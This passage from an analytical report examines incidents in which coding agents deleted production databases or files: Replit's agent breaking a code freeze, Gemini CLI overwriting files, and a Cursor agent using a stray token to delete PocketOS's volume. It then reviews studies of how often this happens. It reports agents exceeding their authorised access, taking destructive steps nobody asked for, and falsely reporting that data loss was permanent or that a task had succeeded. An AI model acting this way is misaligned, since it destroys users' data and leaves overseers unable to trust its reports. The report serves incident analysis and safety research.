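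He kept using Replit. The next day he wrote that nobody could enforce a code freeze on such a platform. Seconds later, he said, the agent broke the freeze again.

### Who vouches for what

News reports mixed together statements from Lemkin, from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, and from the agent. They deserve very different amounts of trust.

| Claim | Who made it | Other support |
|---|---|---|
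| The agent deleted data from the live database | Lemkin | Masad confirmed it |
| Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing | Lemkin, with screenshots | Masad acknowledged complaints about code freezes |
| The database held 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies | The agent | SaaStr later gave the same figures |
| The deletion destroyed months of work | The agent | None; Lemkin was on his ninth day |
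| The agent acted because it "panicked" | The agent | None |
| Rollback was impossible | The agent | None; the rollback worked |

Masad confirmed the deletion on 20 July, writing that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database". He called this unacceptable and said it should never be possible. In the posts that news outlets quoted, he did not endorse the agent's explanation. The Stack points out that Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and doubts that "production" is the right word for a project he had built so quickly.

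The agent's confession is weak evidence of why it deleted the database. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, Lemkin had asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The question already contained most of the answer. He also asked for a severity score out of 100, and the agent gave 95. A language model produces such replies from the text of the conversation, not from a record of why it chose a command, and an apology that mentions panic is a likely continuation of an angry question.

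An agent's claim that it ran a particular command is still worth checking against the log of its commands, though nobody can use the log to confirm a claim that it panicked. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, one commenter argued that asking an agent what went wrong can be useful because the model can reread that log faster than a person can.

Even the practical details in this confession don't establish what deleted the data. The agent named the command as "npm run db:push", according to 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*. Commands with that name usually change a database's structure to match a description in the app's code, and they can delete a table that the description leaves out. But the agent also claimed to have run it after its queries came back empty, so either the data was already gone and this command didn't delete it, or the data was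 still there and the queries came back empty for some other reason. Outsiders can't tell which without the full log.

The claim that the agent tried to cover up the deletion has a similar problem. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) says the agent fabricated reports and user data to hide the deletion. But Lemkin had complained about fake data and reports the day before he announced the deletion, so that fabrication, at least, can't have been an attempt to hide it. The agent's false statement about rollback came afterwards, but it can also be explained without an intent to deceive. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it may have generated a plausible answer without having the information.

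### One database for testing and for customers

Software teams normally separate the development database, which programmers can empty, restructure or break, from the production database, which few people or programs can change. A programmer who wipes the development database by mistake loses some test data and perhaps an hour of work.

Replit gave each app a single database for both development and production. In *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, a post on the company's engineering blog, Thom explains that this made changes simpler but put deployments at risk. A newcomer asked on Replit's user forum, in the thread *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, how to keep an update from overwriting live data, and the reply was that Replit did not directly allow separate databases.

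Because the preview and the live app used the same database, a routine development command could destroy customer records. SaaStr writes that it never imagined the two shared a database, and nobody there had decided that an agent was ready to manage live data. The agent had access to production because of a default in the product, and its user learned this only after the loss. Some agents may come to take higher-stakes actions in this way, without anyone weighing the risk.

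### Why eleven warnings did not help

SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. Like the rule in replit.md, they were text that the model used to produce its next step, and they did not change what the agent's software could do. Throughout the freeze, the agent still had a working connection to the database and permission to delete from it.

A written instruction probably makes a forbidden action less likely, but the remaining risk adds up over a long session. If an agent had an independent 0.1% chance of breaking a freeze on each tool call, the chance of at least one breach over 1,000 calls would be about 63%. These numbers are invented, and repeating the instruction might lower the risk, but it can't eliminate it. If the database itself refuses deletions from the agent's account, the data stays intact no matter how many times the agent issues the command.

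Many commenters said, fairly, that Lemkin should have kept his own backup and read the manual. But Replit sold the service to people with no programming experience, and anyone who types "change nothing" into a product will reasonably expect it to stop. SaaStr reports that nobody could have enforced a true freeze within Replit's design at the time.

### What Replit changed

Masad announced on 20 July that Replit had begun separating development and production databases automatically. SaaStr describes the rest of the response, which came within 72 hours:

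- Replit restricted the agent to the development database by default.
- It extended its checkpoints, the saved versions of a project, and gave the agent access to documentation about them.
- It promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent while it changed nothing.

Replit later launched that mode as Plan Mode. The ordinary mode, in which the agent makes changes, remained the default, according to the company's announcement, carried by PulseAugur. SaaStr had welcomed the idea but doubted it would be a true code freeze.

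Separating the development and production databases was the most important change because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. But an agent could still cause live data to be deleted. According to Replit's 2026 documentation, publishing an app applies any structural changes in the development database to the production one, including deleted columns and tables. If an agent removed a column during development, the live data in that column would disappear when the user published the app. The user chooses when to publish, but may not notice one deleted column among dozens of changes.

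Replit now lets users restore the development database to a checkpoint and the production database to an earlier moment. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, the production history goes back seven days on the company's Core plan. A user on that plan who discovers a deletion after those seven days can't recover the data without another backup.

These changes protected only Replit's customers. Agents on other platforms went on to delete live data, as at PocketOS in April 2026.

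### The Gemini CLI file loss

Days after Lemkin's posts, Anuraag Gupta lost files to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. Gupta, a product manager and not a programmer, was comparing it with Claude Code. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the loss to 21 July and links to his bug report and transcript. The account below follows Gupta's analysis, as told in WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) and Vanlightly's *Remediation*, an essay on how agents recover from mistakes.

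1. Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new folder.
2. The agent replied that it couldn't rename a folder from inside it. It proposed creating the new folder and moving the files there.
3. It ran the command to create the folder. The command failed, but the agent carried on as though the folder existed.
4. It moved the files one by one. When the destination folder doesn't exist, the Windows move command renames the file instead, so each file received the same new name and overwrote the one before.
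5. The agent listed the contents of the original folder, saw no files and reported that this stage was complete.
6. Gupta couldn't find the new folder and asked the agent to undo everything. It tried to retrieve the files from a folder that had never existed.

Suppose the new folder was to be called "archive" and there were three files, A, B and C. Moving A produces a file named "archive" with A's contents. Moving B replaces those contents with B's, and moving C replaces them with C's, so only one file is left.

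Moving a file is usually among the easiest actions to undo, but here the move command destroyed data because of an earlier failure. Waghmare and Sufi's classes wouldn't have accounted for this, because they are based on a call working as requested.

Gupta blames the lack of a "read-after-write" check, which here would have meant confirming that the new folder existed before moving files into it. The agent made one check, in step 5, but it looked in the original folder, which would have been empty whether the files had arrived safely or overwritten one another.

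By step 6, the agent had become so wrong about the state of the files that Vanlightly wouldn't have wanted it to attempt a repair, in case it did more damage. He therefore recommends recovery tools outside the agent's control, such as read-only backups and logs that record each operation before it happens.

### Permanent loss and a mistaken report of it

Both agents ended by telling their users that the data was gone. Gemini CLI called its failure "unacceptable" and "irreversible". If Gupta had no other copy, the loss was irreversible for all but one of the files. The agent wrote that it had sent the files to "an unknown location" and that security limits stopped it from searching outside the project folder. According to Gupta's analysis, this explanation was wrong because most of the files no longer existed.

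Replit's agent was just as definite, but it was wrong, because Lemkin could have restored his data all along. The Stack found the method described in Replit's quick-start guide. The deletion was therefore not irreversible, but it still did harm. The app was without its data until he restored it, and a rollback discards everything added since the chosen checkpoint, including the user's own edits. On Waghmare and Sufi's scale, the deletion would be R3 (hard to recover) if the rollback brought back every record.

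A false report of permanent loss can become true if the user acts on it. Someone who believes it may rebuild the database by hand, cancel the account that holds the backups or let the recovery period run out. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's claim had he known what he later learned. Challenging such a claim is sensible, but the provider's documentation or support staff are better sources than the same agent, which may only guess again.

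Such reports can also distort the public record. On 23 July, Hackaday reported that Replit had no rollback features and that Lemkin had lost everything, even though he had posted four days earlier that the rollback worked. Anyone counting irreversible accidents from news stories could easily have included this one by mistake.

The opposite mistake, a false report of success, can be more dangerous because it gives the user no reason to look for a backup. Gupta received one too, in step 5, after the agent had overwritten nearly all his files. He discovered the loss only because he went looking for the folder.

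## The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 and other damage to live systems

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Lemkin had lost the data of a nine-day-old project at Replit, but PocketOS had paying customers, some of whom had depended on it for five years. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup, and its founder spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings by hand. The hosting company, Railway, then recovered the data, within about three days of the deletion.

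### What the agent did

There are two first-hand accounts. Jer Crane, who founded PocketOS, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X the day after the deletion. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replied a few days later with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Each has an interest in where the blame falls, but they agree on most of the events:

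1. Crane's agent was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a password or key was not the one a service expected. It set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files.
3. It looked for a way to do so and found an API token, a kind of password for programs, in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
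4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, using that token.
5. Railway's API deleted the volume immediately. It held the production database.

Crane puts the time at nine seconds, too short for anyone watching to step in.

Neither account explains how an agent working on a staging task came to use the identifier of a production volume. When Crane asked the agent for its reasons, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. As with Replit's agent, this reply is weak evidence of what caused the action. Crane treats it as an admission that the agent broke every rule it had, but the one system rule the agent quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. The agent also quoted an instruction never to guess,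 which fits the case better.

Later retellings changed important details. Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent found a key for Amazon's cloud, but both first-hand accounts describe a Railway token. The Freedom of the Press Foundation wrote that the developer gave the model access to production. Crane says he never meant to and didn't know the token could delete anything. In practice, the agent could do whatever the credentials within its reach allowed.

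### How the data came back

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. On Saturday morning, rental businesses had no record of the people arriving to collect cars, because the restored backup lacked the last three months of bookings. Crane helped his customers reconstruct the missing bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe was still billing newer customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database.

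On 27 April Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS got all of it back. Crane had already contacted lawyers and had no reason to flatter Railway, so his post is good evidence of the recovery, though he didn't list what came back.

Abdelwahab doesn't state which copy Railway used. Customers can schedule backups of a volume, and Railway keeps daily backups for six days and monthly ones for 89 days, according to its documentation. Crane quotes a warning in the same documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Railway also keeps what Abdelwahab calls disaster backups at another site in case a data centre fails, whether or not the customer has scheduled any backups. These are the most likely source of the copy Railway used. But Abdelwahab also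 writes that the deletion made the scheduled backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, so some of those may have survived too.

Whichever copy it was, PocketOS couldn't reach it without Railway's staff. That makes the deletion R3 (hard to recover) on Waghmare and Sufi's scale, though for a weekend Crane had good reason to think it was R4. Railway's dashboard and documentation gave that impression, whereas at Replit the agent had wrongly reported a permanent loss. The recovery couldn't undo Saturday's disruption. The rental businesses had also kept working from the older copy, so someone presumably had to merge their weekend entries into the recovered database.

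### Six conditions for a grave loss

| Condition | Who controlled it | What would have prevented or limited the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent guessed and went ahead | Anthropic (the model), Cursor (its instructions and guardrails), PocketOS (its project rules) | Asking Crane about the mismatch |
| The agent could read the token | PocketOS | Keeping the token out of files the agent could open |
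| The token could delete production volumes | Railway (token design), PocketOS (choice of token) | A token that could only manage domains |
| The API deleted at once, without confirmation | Railway | The 48-hour delay that the dashboard already had |
| The scheduled backups became unreachable along with the volume | Railway | Backups that the same request couldn't touch |
| PocketOS had no recent copy elsewhere | PocketOS | A nightly export to another company |

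The first four conditions made the deletion possible, and the last two made it a crisis. Railway still had a copy of the data, probably one of its disaster backups, so the loss wasn't permanent.

**Credential scope** is the set of things a credential allows its holder to do. Crane complains that every Railway token effectively lets its holder do anything. Abdelwahab answers that a token can be limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, and that Crane's token had the widest scope, a whole account. He concedes that the process of creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

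These levels restrict where a token works. As Abdelwahab describes them, they don't restrict which operations it can perform, though a separate system for third-party apps does. A token for managing a live service's domains has to work in production, so even a token limited to that environment might have been able to delete the volume. Crane needed a token that could only change domains, so Abdelwahab's claim that "the right scope existed" is doubtful.

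Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's own MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens and leaves none on the user's disk. An agent with access to this server could still bypass it by finding an old token in a file and calling the API directly, which is how this agent got around the protections in Railway's dashboard. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far when he claims that the server's fixed list of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

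**Confirmation and delay** protect against different mistakes. Crane wants every destructive operation to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. He suggests typing the volume's name, among other options, but an agent could supply the name over an API. A code sent to someone's phone would work, provided the agent can't read the messages.

Nobody has to approve a deletion in advance when there is a delay, but somebody has to notice it in time. Crane noticed within minutes. Railway already delayed deletions made through its dashboard by 48 hours, and an earlier engineering post by Abdelwahab describes the program that schedules them. A Railway employee confirmed in sungkhum's thread on the company's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, that the API call the agent used had lacked this grace period. After the incident, Railway extended the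 delay to the API, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

Backups need to be isolated by access permissions as well as by location. A copy in another building is no protection if the credential that deletes the original also deletes the copy. If the data was restored from Railway's disaster backups, that was possible because the agent's request hadn't deleted them too, and not only because they were stored at another site.

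An earlier case involved the same weakness. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), Claude Code was working on a server migration for Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, when it ran destructive commands in Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. The commands deleted the production system and its backups. An AI system wrote the OECD's summary, so it is weak evidence on whether the loss of 2.5 years of data was permanent.

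### Who was at fault

Crane blames both Cursor and Railway, and considers Railway's failures arguably worse because they are part of its design and affect every customer with live data there. He says Cursor advertises guardrails against destroying production environments, and that these didn't work. He put off the question of Anthropic's responsibility. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

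The Daily WTF, a site that collects programming disasters, takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that most cloud companies' APIs don't ask for confirmation either, since a program that presents a valid key has presumably been told to act. In its view, customers are responsible for limiting keys and storing them safely. It compares the API to a table saw, which is safe when used correctly.

This argument is convincing about where PocketOS kept its token. It is less convincing about the token's scope, because Crane may have had no suitable option and Railway admits the choice was unclear. It also rests on the assumption that whoever holds a key knows what the request will do. Abdelwahab acknowledges that this assumption is weaker for agents, which act on an interpretation of a task that can drift from what the user asked for.

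Railway was best placed to prevent the harm, although PocketOS was careless with a token and had no recent backup outside Railway, and the agent took a step nobody had requested. Railway had already written the safeguard and needed only to apply it to one more route. That change protects all its customers, including those who leave tokens in files in the future.

### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

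In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had contributed to an outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and it chose to delete the environment it was working on and rebuild it.

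Amazon confirmed to Reuters that an outage had occurred. In a public rebuttal, Amazon attributed it to "user error" and said it affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions. The company said no customer had contacted it about the outage. Amazon called the interruption brief but gave no duration of its own.

The newspaper's sources also described a second outage, involving another Amazon coding tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event did happen, but elsewhere in Amazon.

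Amazon's and the Financial Times's accounts of the December outage differ less than the headlines suggest. Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro was involved, but calls the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. It blames a misconfigured role, a set of permissions that gave the engineer wider access than expected, and says any tool or person with that role could have caused the same outage. The Financial Times reported that Kiro had the same permissions as its operator, and that the engineers hadn't needed the second approval that such changes normally require.

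Amazon's explanation covers why the deletion was possible, but not why the agent chose to delete a whole environment when a smaller repair might have been enough, or whether an engineer would have done the same. Amazon's internal review may cover this, but it isn't public. Kiro probably contributed, given four sources and no denial of its involvement, and the harm was small. Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for access to production, which fits both explanations. The Financial Times stood by its account in a later article, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*.

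### A database, 48,000 files and a television series

The account of the July 2026 loss of a database hosted on Supabase comes from a single developer's Reddit post, which Antipov (2026) retells for a Russian security news site in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands by itself. The agent used a tool called Prisma to compare two versions of the database's structure. For such comparisons, Prisma uses a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it empties first. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live database.

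Prisma emptied all 22 tables, including the site's users and reviews. It then rebuilt the database structure from an outdated description that omitted two of them, so those two tables disappeared. The developer could restore most of the content from backups and other sources. The technical detail makes the story plausible, and it shows how a comparison command can destroy data when one setting is wrong.

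Less evidence supports the report that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds in September. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* uses the word "allegedly" in its headline, and the site later described the files as part of a personal project. The number of files also gives little idea of the loss. A single file can hold a year of original work, but a modest programming project can contain tens of thousands of files of other people's code, which its owner can download again in minutes.

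The loss in the October case was larger, but an agent may not have been involved. The Swedish channel TV4 postponed a season of *The Challenge* from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. Anonymous sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that Mastiff, the production company, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* cites the newspaper's estimate that several hundred days of work were lost.

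TV4 first denied that an agent had been acting independently, then announced that its investigation had found the cause to be "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* also includes the denial, despite its headline. TV4 and its supplier might prefer to blame an ordinary mistake rather than a rogue agent, but Aftonbladet's sources are unnamed and nobody has published any logs. Both sides agree that the edit is gone, the backup failed and the raw footage survived. The deletion shouldn't count as a loss caused by an agent unless better evidence appears.

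### Larger losses, or more reporting?

The PocketOS deletion is the best evidence that losses grew. In the best-documented cases of July 2025, Lemkin was without a prototype's data for about a day and Gupta lost a folder of files. Both had chosen to try an agent. The PocketOS deletion disrupted rental businesses and people waiting for their cars, none of whom had made that choice.

The PocketOS deletion is only one case, though, and the data was recovered. The other 2026 reports mostly concern individual developers. In August, for instance, Tom's Hardware covered two people who lost the contents of their home directories, in *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* and *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. These cases are hard on the owners, but they are the same kind of loss as Gupta's. They also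 weren't the first, since Crane lists earlier deletions by Cursor's agent, including one in December 2025 after a user had told it not to run anything.

The number of people using agents was also growing quickly, as the Codex figures show. When there are more accidents, the worst one tends to be worse, even if the typical accident stays the same. If one accidental deletion in 50 hits a business with customers of its own, the chance of at least one such case is about 33% in 20 deletions and about 87% in 100. A case like PocketOS could therefore have appeared in 2026 even if agents had not become more dangerous per task, although the total harm would still have risen.

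News stories can't separate these explanations, because they omit accidents that nobody posts about and the far larger number of tasks that go well. Hosting companies could collect better data. Railway, for example, could count how often customers cancel a deletion during the 48-hour window and compare that with all deletions made through its API. It would first need a way to tell agents from ordinary scripts, and in April its API treated their requests identically.

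## How often coding agents do destructive things nobody asked for

Without data from hosting companies, estimates of how often agents do unrequested damage come from researchers working with complaints, incident reports, shared session logs and tests. The first two supply counts of incidents. The number on record is roughly:

reported incidents = tasks × chance of harm per task × chance that someone reports the harm

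If people give agents five times as many tasks, reports of harm will grow about fivefold, even if each task is as safe as before. Calculating the failure rate from the number of reports therefore requires knowing how many tasks agents attempted and how much of the harm went unreported.

### What developers complain about

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) collected 16,586 GitHub issues (public bug reports and complaints from users) from the repositories of 13 models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures, leaving 789. Three people read those and confirmed 547.

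Of the 547 failures, 134 (24.5%) involved destructive operations, meaning unauthorised commands that permanently delete data, code or system files. 170 failures (31.1%) led to some form of data loss. A failure can have several labels. The most common was breaking an explicit instruction, which applied to 221 failures (40.4%).

Al Hasan and Biswas rated 150 failures as critical, which they define as causing immediate, irreversible harm. In one of their examples, an agent deleted more than 3,000 lines of working code. In another, an agent set up a $375-a-month database for 35 megabytes of data, and the developer noticed six months later, when the bill had reached $2,400. The money was probably gone, but the deleted code may have been recoverable, as Lemkin's data was.

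The study attributes 244 failures (44.6%) to agents putting the task ahead of a user's restriction, 141 to agents treating passwords or security code like any other file, and 136 to agents acting on a misunderstanding of the system. The causes are less certain than the counts because public issues rarely include a full log of what the agent did. Some of the quoted evidence is the agent's own apology, which is as unreliable here as it was at Replit. Al Hasan and Biswas also examined 15 failures more closely and attributed nine to the model and six to the surrounding software. That sample is too small to show which of the two needs fixing more.

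More than 65% of the failures happened during bug fixing or setup and configuration. These tasks may be riskier because the agent needs permission to change things, but the high share could also reflect how often developers ask for them. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they can't estimate the chance of failure for any kind of task. The 134 destructive failures make up 0.8% of all 16,586 issues, but this is a share of complaints. It is unrelated to Anthropic's finding that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible.

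The monthly numbers don't show a trend in risk either. The researchers assigned 47 failure labels to issues from June 2025, 182 for August, 99 for October and 179 for December. The issues don't show how many people used the tools in those months.

### Why the Agent Incident Registry gives no rate or trend

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of incidents and demonstrated weaknesses from sources such as security advisories, company disclosures, press reports and court records. In 92 of them, something went wrong without an attacker, and 87 of those (95%) did real harm. People seldom publicise mistakes that hurt nobody, so the share among all such failures is probably lower.

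The 92 cases also include systems other than the agents discussed here. The registry's breakdowns imply that 44 concern physical machines that don't run on generative AI. A generative system itself took the action in only 38 cases, and 34 of those caused real harm.

Kumar and colleagues don't calculate a failure rate because they don't know how many agents are in use or how many tasks those agents performed. They also count each incident once, whether it is a malware campaign with thousands of victims or one person's lost folder. They don't infer a trend because press attention, regulation, adoption and researchers' tools change from year to year, and each affects how many incidents become public. As a precedent, they cite NASA's warning that reports to its voluntary aviation reporting system can't show how often incidents happen or whether they are becoming more common.

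Of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, 81 (24%) involved real harm, but that share depends on which sources are included. One security research site supplied 75 of the records, none of which involved real harm. The share rises to 31% without that site and to 40% without the ten largest sources. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, so the employer has a commercial interest in what the registry includes.

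Individual records can be wrong too. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) checked 253 incident records against the most detailed sources they could find. They corrected 76 records, usually to fix a number, date or model name, and found that sources contradicted two more, including the one about the supposed deletion of the Swedish television series.

Kumar and colleagues also could not analyse whether anyone could undo the harm or how much money it cost, because too few of the registry's sources reported either.

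### Does autonomy explain the 54%?

Among the 336 records, real harm occurred in 54% of those about fully autonomous systems and 8% of those about systems that needed a person's approval. Most of this gap comes from how the incidents became public, so it isn't strong evidence for keeping a person in charge.

| How the incident became public | Approval needed: real harm / records | Fully autonomous: real harm / records |
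|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 1 / 1 | 17 / 17 |
| Failure with no attacker | 1 / 1 | 13 / 16 |
| Weakness reported to the maker | 0 / 13 | 1 / 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 / 10 | 1 / 6 |
| **Total** | **2 / 25 (8%)** | **32 / 59 (54%)** |

Reported weaknesses and research demonstrations, which usually describe harm that could happen but hasn't, make up 23 of the 25 records about systems that need approval, but only 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous ones. Attacks in real use and failures without an attacker usually become public because someone was harmed.

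Comparing similar records removes most of the difference. Among attacks and failures in real use, harm occurred in both records about systems needing approval and in 30 of the 33 about autonomous ones. Among reported weaknesses and demonstrations, it occurred in none of the 23 records about systems needing approval and in two of the 26 about autonomous ones. Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares for the whole registry as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of records, and got 41% for systems needing approval and 45% for fully autonomous ones.

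Approval may still prevent harm despite that calculation, which depends heavily on one or two records for systems needing approval. The registry also probably misses the cases where approval worked, because when a person refuses a dangerous command, nothing happens and nobody files a report. Measuring the effect of approval would require counting the tasks run with and without it, preferably with tasks assigned at random to each method.

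### Damage in 20,574 ordinary sessions

Session logs avoid part of this problem because they include work that went well. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. Developers had published the logs or agreed to share them. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to look for points where the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass discarded nearly half of the candidates as unsupported, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

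GPT-5.4 then classified the consequences. Some developers used an agent inside a code editor, while others used one on the command line, usually for broader tasks.

| Consequence | All episodes | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost effort or trust only | 90.50% | 89.96% | 91.49% |
| Damage, easily reversed | 8.44% | 8.93% | 7.56% |
| Damage, hard to reverse | 0.07% | 0.05% | 0.11% |
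| No damage, or impossible to tell | 0.99% | 1.07% | 0.84% |

Easily reversed damage occurred 1,361 times, or about once in 15 sessions. Damage that was hard to reverse occurred 11 times, or about once in 1,900 sessions. In one case an agent finalised a software release without confirmation, and in another it rewrote a project's history and deleted work that the developer hadn't saved in it.

The figures for hard-to-reverse damage represent only about five cases in editors and six on the command line, so the apparent doubling means little. There is better evidence that damage reached systems outside the project more often on the command line (7.82% of damaging episodes) than in editors (1.60%). This matters for recovery because five of the 11 hard-to-reverse cases affected outside systems, while only one was confined to the code or the task itself.

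The figure of 11 is uncertain. When Tang and colleagues compared the model's severity labels with human judgements on 100 episodes, they matched in only 64%, and the two human judges agreed with each other on just 71%. If one in 100 of the "easily reversed" cases was actually hard to reverse, the total would more than double. The method also misses any damage that the developer didn't notice or mention during the session, such as a missing table discovered the next day. The logs come from people willing to share their work, so they leave out most private company systems, where a deletion could do far more harm.

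The contrast with GitHub still shows how much more likely people are to report serious failures. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 27% of the GitHub failures they studied as critical, while only 0.07% of the episodes in ordinary sessions did damage that was hard to reverse. The definitions differ, but probably not by enough to explain a nearly 400-fold gap. People don't usually open a public issue when an agent misunderstands a request and soon corrects itself.

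Tang and colleagues warn against attributing the low figure to the agents themselves. In 91% of the cases where a log showed that a problem had been resolved, the agent fixed it only after the developer objected. Developers who leave an agent to work alone lose this chance to step in.

### Harmless requests with something to break

A controlled test can set the number of tasks in advance and record every action, including those a user would miss. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 500 scenarios in which an agent could finish a harmless task without overstepping. In one, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, some project files and an old settings file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent deletes the junk files and asks about the rest.

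The researchers checked that a scripted reckless agent would set off more "traps" than a scripted cautious one in each scenario. They then ran four coding products with several models, about 7,500 runs in all, and counted a run as overeager if it set off at least one trap. Three of the models ran in every product:

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
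| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

With their own companies' models, Codex CLI (GPT-5.3-Codex) overstepped in 13.8% of runs and Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) in 16.9%. The software around a model made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source agent that tends to ask before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more of the tasks than the other three agents, so its low rate didn't come from doing less.

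These percentages also count actions that destroy nothing, such as reading a private file or changing an unrelated setting. Claude Code had a much higher rate with Sonnet 4.6 than with GLM-4.6, but it set off fewer traps rated critical (14 versus 39).

A repeat run of only some of the models gives separate figures for deletion. On cleanup tasks, 8.0% of Claude Code's runs were overeager, compared with 9.3% for Codex CLI, 20.0% for OpenHands and 36.0% for Gemini CLI. On tasks where the trap was destroying data, the share was zero for Claude Code and OpenHands, 2.7% for Codex CLI and 12.8% for Gemini CLI. Each group of tasks had only 25 scenarios, but the cleanup figures suggest that the most cautious product overall may not be the most cautious about deleting files.

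Fixed rules determined whether a trap had gone off. Two people reviewed 50 runs, agreeing with 19 of the 25 that the rules had flagged and finding no missed cases among the other 25. All six false alarms came from scenarios in which files change while the agent is working. Removing those scenarios would lower Claude Code's overall rate in the repeat run from 12.4% to about 10%.

Qu and colleagues emphasise the effect of stating limits in the request. In 76 hand-picked scenarios, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the request didn't spell out what was allowed, and in none when it did. In the full set, though, the difference was only 2.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Clear limits may help a lot in some situations, but the larger test gives little reason to expect such a large effect in general.

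Every scenario in these tests contains a trap, so none of these figures is the chance that an agent will overstep on an ordinary task. If one real task in 50 contained a trap, and an agent fell into it 10% of the time, the agent would overstep on 0.2% of tasks. Nobody has measured how common such traps are in real work. *SNARE* (2026), a later test of four products with five models, found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 runs. It has the same limitation, and it searches for scenarios that provoke the behaviour, so its higher figure doesn't show that agents got worse.

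Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline instead of inventing scenarios, and paired each with a matched version that lacked only the suspected cause. For the Replit case, the software tests used the live database in the rebuilt incident and a temporary one in the matched version. Agents built on five models repeated the reported mistakes in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the matched versions.

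This is better evidence of cause than a user's complaint. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced harm for all five models, but most of the harm remained when the warning only restated the rule. This suggests a different explanation from the instruction-breaking that dominates the GitHub study. In many of these cases, the agent may have known the rule but not realized that its next command would break it.

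### Frequency, severity and direction

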